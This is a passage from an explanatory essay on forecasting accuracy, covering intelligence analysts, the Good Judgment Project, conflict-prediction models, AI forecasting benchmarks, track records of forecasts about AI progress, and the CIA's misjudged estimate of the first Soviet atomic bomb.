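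Working conditions also differed. Tetlock's experts probably answered many questions off the top of their heads, while the Canadian analysts had to defend each forecast to a manager, which may have made them cautious. The analysts were underconfident, especially on hard or important questions. Mandel and Barnes improved the analysts' calibration by making their forecasts more extreme, so that 75% became about 92%, but they warn other agencies not to copy this correction without studying their own records. Caution can explain why the analysts weren't overconfident, but it doesn't help anyone tell which events will happen.

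Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, which suggests that experience helps. But experience may hinder analysts when a familiar system is about to break down. John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, observed that the analysts quickest to recognise East Germany's disintegration were new to the subject, according to a discussion in Edge (2015).

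The Canadian forecasts covered the year of the Arab Spring, but the overall score doesn't show whether the analysts foresaw it. Ten forecasts that each gave a 10% chance to events that happened would account for only about 0.005 of the average score of 0.074.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a four-year forecasting tournament among five research teams. The teams had to submit predictions by 9 a.m. every day, The Atlantic reports. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led a team called the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and assigned them to work in different ways.

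*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) analyses 694,442 of the project's forecasts, which 9,480 volunteers made on 303 yes-or-no questions. One question was whether Serbia would officially become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. The volunteers made forecasts between 1 and 549 days ahead and could change their answers as news arrived.

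Working in a team improved accuracy by about 10%, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that a short course in probabilistic reasoning improved it by 6% to 11%. The volunteer forecasters were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points on average, and by 1 point if they had both training and a team.

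The project's total lead was much larger. Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”* quotes Tetlock and Gardner's claim that the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Training and teamwork alone can't account for this, and the rest probably came mostly from finding the best forecasters and combining their answers well.

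Each year the project put the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, called superforecasters, into elite teams. If their accuracy had been only luck, it should have fallen back to the average the following year. But *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, by Mellers and colleagues, found that forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent over two years among 743 participants. The better forecasters tended to score higher on reasoning tests, know more about politics, be more open-minded and update their forecasts more often.

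The project combined the answers by giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records who updated often, then moving the average away from 50%. This can help when forecasters have different information. Suppose three forecasters begin with even odds, and each sees a different, independent sign that is three times as likely if the event is coming. Each says 75%, so their average is also 75%, but someone who had seen all three signs would put the odds at 27 to 1, or 96%. If all three had seen the same sign, 75% would be right.

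Since nobody knows how much of the evidence forecasters share, statisticians choose a correction somewhere in between. They raise the odds to a power, which they call *a*:

adjusted odds = (average odds)^*a*

With *a* = 1.5, the value Martin used, average odds of 3 to 1 become about 5.2 to 1, or 84%. Martin tried to beat this combined forecast with more elaborate statistical models and failed.

The project's most famous claim is that its volunteers beat professional analysts who could read secret intelligence. It rests on a 2015 comparison by Goldstein and colleagues, which found that the project's best combined forecasts were more accurate than those of a prediction market open only to intelligence staff. In a prediction market, people trade bets on an event, and the price serves as its probability. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin argued in 2022, however, that much of the gap came from how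 the project combined its forecasts, because a prediction market among its own volunteers did only about as well as the analysts' market.

That objection seems right. The comparison shows that well-run polls of volunteers can at least match a thinly traded market of analysts, which is still impressive. It doesn't show that secret information is useless, or that an individual volunteer would beat an analyst working full time on the question.

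### Distant events and new wars

Tetlock reported that his experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score worse at longer horizons. The table uses the example of a government with a steady 1% chance of falling each month and a forecaster who knows only that figure.

| Time ahead | Chance the government falls | Expected Brier score |
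|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3% | 0.03 |
| 1 year | 11% | 0.10 |
| 5 years | 45% | 0.25 |

At five years, the forecaster scores no better than someone who always says 50%. This is one reason to be wary of comparing the Canadian analysts with Tetlock's experts.

Accuracy falls at different rates on different subjects. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published the results of forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. A nuclear programme takes years and needs particular factories and skills, so a specialist has something to observe. Borders can change quickly, as when the Soviet Union broke up within months of a failed coup.

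Statistical models of war have a different weakness, which is that much of their accuracy comes from wars that have already started. Suppose 30 of 160 countries are at war. Over the next year, 27 of them remain at war, three return to peace, and three peaceful countries go to war. Predicting that every country will stay as it is would be right for 154 of the 160, but would miss every new war.

Samuel Bazzi and colleagues (2022) tested more sophisticated models on unusually detailed local records from Colombia and Indonesia. The models reliably identified places where violence persisted, but predicted new outbreaks and escalations poorly. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call the start of a war in a previously peaceful country the "hard problem" of conflict prediction, because such wars are rare. They found that changes in the topics newspapers cover give some warning. But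 a country near the top of their risk ranking will usually stay at peace, as with the Political Instability Task Force's ranking.

IARPA later held a competition that combined people with statistical models. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes how 1,085 users answered 398 questions over eight months. Adding machine forecasts made the combined answers more accurate, and simple models usually beat complicated ones. But the main model could forecast only 177 of the questions, such as the price of petrol in Nairobi, because the rest lacked a suitable series of past data.

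### Testing the usual remedies

Intelligence services have taught analysis of competing hypotheses for decades. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised it to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports the explanation they favour. The analyst lists all the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks where the evidence conflicts with an explanation, and prefers the explanation with the fewest conflicts. In October 1973, Egyptian troop movements would have fitted both an exercise and a war, but the Soviet evacuation would have counted against an exercise.

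Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem with a known answer and randomly assigned them either to use the analysis of competing hypotheses or to work as they liked. Those using the technique skipped some of its steps. There was mixed evidence that it reduced bias, and some signs that it made judgements less consistent. In a 2018 study by Mandel and colleagues, analysts who used the technique were slightly less accurate than those who didn't. The researchers then adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and averaged them across analysts, which reduced the error by 61%.

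In these experiments, the researchers supplied both the explanations and the evidence, so they could not test whether the table helps analysts think of explanations they would otherwise have missed. Such help would have been the table's main benefit in 1973 or 2023.

Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) ran a similar test of devil's advocacy, comparing groups in which one member really disagreed with groups in which one member only pretended to. Genuine dissent did more to stimulate new solutions. The experiment measured ideas rather than the accuracy of forecasts, so it is only indirect evidence about warning.

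Tetlock tested scenario exercises, which planners use to widen people's imaginations. He asked some of his experts how likely Canada was to break up, then asked again after dividing the possibilities into detailed stories about elections, referendums and recessions. Their probabilities added up to 100% on the simple question but to an average of 158% on the detailed stories, and to 209% among the foxes, because each story seemed plausible by itself. When Tetlock made the experts bring the total back to 100%, the foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. Scenarios may still help people think of new possibilities, but they are a poor way to judge how likely those possibilities are.

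Stating probabilities as numbers has better support. In 1961 American military planners gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. Their report to President Kennedy called this "a fair chance", which he took as encouraging. In Hidden Brain's *Guessing Games*, Tetlock says people understand "distinct possibility" as anything from about 20% to 80%.

Numerical probabilities also convey more information than verbal categories. When researchers rounded forecasts from IARPA's tournament to the few categories that intelligence agencies use, such as "likely" and "very likely", the forecasts became less accurate. The superforecasters lost the most accuracy, because the small differences between their probabilities had reflected real differences in how likely events were.

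But putting a number on a judgement can make it look better than it is. In survey experiments by Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017), national security professionals who received numerical estimates became more cautious about risky actions and more interested in gathering information. Those who had to produce the estimates themselves, however, became more overconfident, particularly if they were poor forecasters. An agency that adopts numerical estimates therefore also needs to score them and show analysts the results.

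### Machine forecasters in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of language models. The test generates half its questions automatically from records such as share prices or counts of conflict deaths. The other half, called market questions, come from forecasting sites where people have already estimated the probability of each answer.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from three companies, Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the answers of several models. The margins of error overlap widely, so the results are consistent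 with equal accuracy but don't prove it.

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' work, disputed the comparison. Its post *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. An earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, adds that they had to answer many questions quickly, with about eight people on each, while the company normally uses at least 16. The machines have also answered different questions since that round, so the institute has to adjust statistically for difficulty.

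These objections are fair, although the company has a commercial reason to make them. They mean nobody has yet compared the best machines with a superforecasting team working in its usual way. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy the market probabilities. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used the benchmark's data to calculate how well a system would score by copying them. The figures below are from August 2026, on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100.

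| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| The benchmark's own models, without the market probability | 51.5 |
| The same models, with it | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies the probability shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market probability they had been given. None did demonstrably better, once he allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters had also seen the market probabilities, so this result is not evidence that humans forecast better than machines. The crowd is usually wrong before a surprise, so a system that mostly repeats the crowd's opinion is unlikely to give warning.

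Another test reduced the risk of copying by hiding the human forecasts. In early 2026 Metaculus, a forecasting site, compared ten of its professional forecasters with the ten best automated systems on 99 questions. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, a gap that could be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. Good Judgment's statement that the professionals win these contests "by a large margin" is therefore out of date.

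The questions on both platforms are mostly short-term, and few resemble the outbreak of an unexpected war. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested language models on a situation closer to that. They chose 11 moments in the Middle East conflict between 27 February and 6 March 2026 and, for each one, gave the models news reports meant to predate it. The models then answered 42 questions whose answers the researchers could later check, such as whether Iran would retaliate or try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

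Before the first strikes, most of the models predicted war. Their stated reason was that the United States had sent too large a force to withdraw without losing credibility. But when the researchers asked separately about diplomacy, some of the same models answered that Washington would probably rely on sanctions and talks. Overall, the models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics involving many parties.

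Li and colleagues say they did not intend the study as a benchmark. They also chose the turning points in hindsight, which is much easier than recognising them in advance. The models may also have had access to some later news. One model's answer for 28 February discusses the appointment of a new Iranian supreme leader, which the study's timeline dates to 3 March.

Better AI would not remove every cause of surprise. In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026) argues that AI systems will still lack data on closed countries such as North Korea, and that they can't make a leader listen. Both points fit the cases of missed warnings. He also says that systems trained on the past will tend to repeat mistakes like the one in 1962, when American analysts reasoned that Moscow would not put missiles in Cuba because it had never put them anywhere similar. This prediction is less certain, since human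 analysts relied on precedent too, and several models in the Middle East study generated reasons why the new conflict would not follow the pattern of June 2025.

### Events too rare to score

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, argues that a good average score is little evidence that a forecaster can predict the events that do the most damage. The question "Will this war kill more than 1,000 people?" has the same answer whether 1,001 people die or ten million. A few wars and pandemics account for most of the deaths from such events, so someone deciding how much to spend on protection needs to know how bad the worst cases could be.

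Scores also barely reflect mistakes about the probability of rare events. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 0% will have an expected Brier score only 0.0001 worse than one who says 1%. Even over 100 independent questions of this kind, there is a 37% chance that no disaster happens. The forecaster who said 0% would then have the better score, even though anyone who believed him would have taken no precautions.

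In a 2013 paper with Taleb, Tetlock accepted the distinction between yes-or-no forecasts and real losses. When Taleb later attacked the forecasting tournaments, Tetlock, Mellers and a colleague replied in 2022 that the tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts judge probabilities, not to measure the risk of extreme disasters. That purpose required questions that could be settled soon. In signal detection terms, superforecasters try to catch more events without raising many false alarms, while Taleb will accept many false alarms to avoid ruin.

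Tetlock and his colleagues also ask in their reply how Taleb can decide which disasters deserve expensive precautions without a rough idea of their probabilities. This is a strong point, because no government can prepare fully for everything. But Tetlock's team admits that it doesn't know how much its methods improve estimates of rare disasters. A precaution might be worth taking at a 0.1% risk but not at 0.01%, and no tournament has shown that anyone can tell those two risks apart.

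Researchers can partly test forecasts of disasters by asking about the steps that lead to them. In early 2022, tournament organisers could have asked forecasters whether Russia would move blood supplies to the Ukrainian border within two weeks. Such questions can be answered soon, and there are enough of them to score. Estimating the probability of war from the answers still requires a theory of what the steps mean, and French intelligence got this wrong.

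## Where have forecasts of AI progress gone wrong?

Since 2021 forecasters have usually underestimated how fast AI systems would improve at tests of mathematics, language and programming. Their overestimates have mostly been about how soon AI would change people's work. The record covers only a few years, but many of the forecasters gave probabilities for results that anyone could later check.

### The tournament of 2022

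The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants between June and October 2022. Some were specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, chosen for their past accuracy. They went through four stages of discussion, and the institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

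By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* MATH contains competition problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages.

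| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad is a yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians. In July 2025 AI systems solved five of its six problems, enough for a gold medal. Forecasters had given this result a 2.3% chance, but one such miss is not strong evidence of bad forecasting. If 38 independent events each have a 2.3% chance, there is a 59% chance that at least one of them happens. It is more worrying that the superforecasters gave low probabilities to all four results.

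The four results were not independent, however, because the rapid improvement of large language models drove all of them. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts', a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. Counting them as one surprise is more accurate and gives a ratio between 2 and 4, which is only weak evidence that the experts understood AI better.

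The superforecasters who underestimated AI also overestimated green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Domain experts did worse on both questions, with median forecasts of $3.50 and 0.60 million tonnes. The experts had expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

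Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual participants did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

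The institute had also hoped to learn whose views about the long run deserved more trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, so the results don't support either those who fear a catastrophe or those who dismiss it. This was not a strong test, though, because the accuracy score also covered subjects such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and may be a poor measure of judgement about AI.

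### Steinhardt's contest

Forecasters had already had a warning. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist whose group had created MATH, offered prizes for forecasts of the best AI scores on four tests by the end of June each year from 2022 to 2025. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the following estimates for 2022 from professional forecasters on a site called Hypermind.

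| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best AI score on the MATH test in 2021 was 6.9%. One person had told Steinhardt's group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. Steinhardt was surprised that forecasters expected a score above 50% by 2025, but AI reached that level three years early.

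The size of the miss depended on luck. Google published Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the record at closing would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The delay would not have made the longer-range forecasts accurate. Steinhardt had also paid a respected group, Samotsvety, to forecast the 2026 MATH score, and 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

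Hypermind's website limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which made some of them look more confident than they were. The limit explains only part of the error. One forecaster, Eli Lifland, later said that even if he could have entered a wider range, the MATH result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile.

In July 2022 Steinhardt forecast benchmark scores for June 2023. The best MATH score that June was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. In Steinhardt (2023), *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, he ranked himself and the Metaculus crowd first, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and then Hypermind. Because the tournament's forecasts for 2024 could not yet be checked against results, he compared them with Metaculus's newer estimates. The 2024 results, which the institute published in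 September 2025, support his ranking of the experts above the superforecasters on AI.

### Getting the scores right and the revenue wrong

By 2025 some forecasters had learned to expect rapid improvement. Early that year the website AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly its own readers and followers, for forecasts. In this distinctive group, half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would be disastrous. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the group's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

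| Measure | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
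| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were very good. Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 did about as well as those who expected them sooner, so the results don't show which group is right about the longer term.

The revenue forecast was the worst underestimate. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents an outdated starting figure. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If respondents had applied the growth implied by their forecast to that figure, they would have forecast about $22 billion, which would have closed two fifths of the gap. The rest of the error arose because they did not expect revenue to grow almost fivefold in a year.

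The overestimate for SWE-bench may partly reflect a faulty benchmark. Epoch AI doubted that bad questions had held scores down, since other checks suggested that only 5% to 10% of them were flawed. But in February 2026 OpenAI reported that, of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59% had tests that reject correct answers. Those problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so even a perfect programmer might have struggled to reach 88%.

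### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the plan to record what each group believes about AI and why, and to score the forecasts as results arrive.

The first results from a late-2025 survey resemble those of 2022. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five.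 The forecast was still wrong, but GPT-5.2's apparent four-year lead over it comes from solving about three more problems than the experts expected.

The panel also forecast a measure called the time horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives them software tasks and estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time, which is called its 80% time horizon. A system with a three-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that would take a person three hours, though it may not take three hours itself.

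When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

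Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. In 2025, METR estimated that its main measure, the 50% horizon, had doubled at about that rate since 2019, and said that growth might have sped up in 2024. The experts' forecast therefore roughly matched the long-run trend, but not the faster recent one. However, one unusually good model is weak evidence about the trend, and the question does not close until the end of 2026.

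The panel also forecast AI's progress in forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasting test by 2028, and denies that this made them "bullish". The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had extended a straight line through past scores and projected that AI would equal superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably drawn level. The superforecasters may still be right, because their forecast was about AI winning rather than drawing level. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that Metaculus's professionals led the ten best automated systems by only 0.26 points per question, which could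 easily be chance, but that four of the ten professionals individually beat every system.

### What the panel's questions measured

Critics have objected to one of the panel's best-known questions. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked the experts to predict what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

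But a share of votes is not a probability. An expert who is certain that "slow" will win with 60% of the panel's votes should answer 60%, not 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording after a blogger known as titotal explained the mistake, according to its *Introducing LEAP*.

The descriptions were also demanding. Even under "slow" progress, AI could do half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and household robots could make coffee, so someone who expected less had no lower option to choose. One of the researchers replied that the wording "best match" covers such people, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. If so, people who gave the same answer may have meant very different things by it. These objections do not affect the questions about benchmark scores, which have definite answers.

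Wording matters even more for remote risks. In an earlier survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw example odds, such as those of being struck by lightning.

### Forecasts that came too early

Overoptimistic forecasts of AI progress date back to the field's early years. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the world champion in a match until 1997.

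AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that tracks famous predictions. By September 2026 five of its 11 had come due, and four of those had failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.
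- Elon Musk said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AI agents might join the workforce in 2025.

The website chooses the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its success rate of one in five is weak evidence about ordinary forecasters. Three of the four failures also came from people who run AI companies and benefit from excitement about them. Some failures were smaller than others. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, so Amodei's forecast was at least eight months early for his own company, and probably much more for others.

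Metaculus users' median date for "weakly general AI" has also slipped, from around 2026 in forecasts made in 2023 and 2024 to August 2028 in July 2026. This doesn't necessarily mean the earlier forecasts were mistaken. Suppose someone correctly thinks there is a 30% chance each year that such a system will appear. Until it does, their median date will always be about two years away, so it will move a year later every year. The question also requires a single system to pass several odd tests, including an old Atari game and a conversation test modelled on a competition that no longer takes place. Some of the delay may come from doubts about whether anyone will run these tests.

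The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025, in which AI takes over most AI research within about two years. In a 2026 update, the group judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Its largest error was to expect much more public concern about AI than there has been, as AI Digest's respondents also did. It also expected China to bring its leading AI projects together by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. The group chose the measures and graded itself, so an independent assessment might be harsher, but few forecasters publish their own errors in such detail.

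Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows how uneven forecasting errors can be. In January 2026 the blog listed five tasks that it gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that it gave about a 20% chance. At those odds, AI would be expected to do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. By mid-August it had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest Olympiad problem, and had probably made a simple visual novel. It had also proved new theorems good enough for a leading mathematics journal, although it might not have been able to write the paper. But there was no clear case of AI organising a child's birthday party, and it was nowhere near organising a wedding.

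The author concludes that progress was 30% to 50% faster than expected. The count at that point was also consistent with good calibration, though more than four months remained. The author admits choosing tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

### Data the forecasters did not have

AI companies know their results before outsiders do. A forecaster who took part in both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament recalls avoiding the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. This is good evidence that some of the relevant data were secret, but it comes from one person. The secrecy probably explains little of the error, since Steinhardt's July 2022 forecast was close and he made it before GPT-4 had finished training.

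Forecasters sometimes learned of public results too late. In the tournament's early stage, superforecasters put their 95th percentile for the 2024 score on the MATH benchmark at 55%, although Minerva reached 50% at about that time. They later raised their estimates, and one quoted Steinhardt's results as a warning not to underestimate progress again. Their final forecasts were still too low, so the delay explains only part of the error.

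Benchmarks also become uninformative when scores are close to zero or close to the maximum. In 2021 models failed almost every MATH problem, so forecasters had hardly any trend to extend. Once models solve nearly every problem, a benchmark can no longer show which model is better or how much further they have improved.

A high score can be uninformative even before that if everyone expects it. In a pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times faster before 2029, and how various results would change their forecasts. The median forecast was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Learning that AI had beaten people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would have changed their forecasts little, because many already expected it. A win at month-long research projects would have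 moved the experts' median to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%.

No such result would have settled the disagreement about what happens next. Even when they assumed much faster progress, the two groups still disagreed widely about the chance of extreme events, such as world energy use doubling in a year. The sample was tiny, so the figures are only suggestive, but they help explain why years of rising scores have not ended the argument.

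### A theory of loss, not of abilities

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, write that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. One likely reason is that the best theory of AI progress predicts the wrong quantity. Researchers train a language model to predict the next piece of text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power:

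loss ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

Ten times as much computing power cuts a language model's loss by about 11%. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power, but that some abilities remained hard to predict.

When a model improves smoothly, its test score can still rise suddenly, for example if a problem takes ten steps and the model must get every step right.

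| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Someone who saw only the scores of 3% and 11% might not expect a score of 60% soon. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability come from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring, and that the improvement looks gradual when researchers give partial credit. Partial-credit scores help a forecaster only if someone has published them.

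The gap between loss and abilities is well established, but there is less evidence that it caused the bad forecasts, since few forecasters said they had relied on scaling laws. New methods mattered as well as size. Minerva's developers, for example, trained it further on mathematical text and had it write out its reasoning. When Steinhardt reviewed his forecast for 2023, he found that he had foreseen most sources of improvement but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data.

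Forecasters also lack a good theory of how test scores turn into effects on the world. Hinton concluded too quickly that AI would replace radiologists because it could read images. AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue, even though they forecast most of the test scores well. Errors in both directions suggest that forecasters don't understand the link well, and not just that they are too excited or too cautious.

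### The pull of "no change"

The evidence for errors of judgement is strongest where other people used the same public information and did better. In the summer of 2022, Hypermind's forecasters predicted that the best MMLU score the following June would be 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining two published methods would give about 74.2%. The forecasters were in effect predicting that nobody would do this for a year, and the actual score was far outside their range. The site displayed the current record beside each question, which may have pulled their estimates down towards it.

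Superforecasters may have had a more general habit of expecting little to change. They earned their reputations mainly on political questions, where most governments survive and most wars do not start, so forecasts that stay close to the present are usually right. Predicting no change also did well across the tournament's 38 questions. The same habit would lead to large errors in a field where the best score can rise from 7% to 50% in a year. This explanation fits the superforecasters' lower estimates for all four AI results, but nobody measured how much weight they gave to the present. It also cannot explain why they expected too much of hydrogen and carbon capture.

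If superforecasters had this habit, it has weakened. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, they raised their estimates of AI's eventual importance about twice as much as experts did. By that spring, their median date for AI reaching an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median.

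## How far do the lessons of these failures apply to AI?

The closest precedent for surprise about AI is the first Soviet atomic test, on 29 August 1949. American analysts had been trying to estimate how quickly a rival would master a technology that depended on scarce materials and secret research. The test came almost four years before the date they thought most likely.

### The Soviet bomb

The CIA told President Harry Truman in its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (6 July 1948) that a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" by mid-1950 but that the most probable date was mid-1953. The agency could not determine how far the project had got, so it filled the gaps from American, British and Canadian experience.

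People have since described the error very differently. In October 1949 the CIA's director told a congressional committee that the agency had been wrong by only a few months, according to Burr (2009). This was roughly true of the earliest date in the forecast, but the committee's chairman then read out the most probable date. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, cite the same memorandum for their claim that the test came at least five years sooner than expected, which fits neither date. When a forecast contains two dates, its author can later defend whichever was closer, and AI forecasters who give a median and a wide range can do the same.

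*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in October 1946 analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Further work led them to favour the end of that range, which made the estimate more precise but less accurate. They based it mainly on the supply of uranium. The United States controlled nearly all the known ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1% or 2%, and Western governments had restricted exports of processing equipment. The analysts did not know that the Soviet Union was already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

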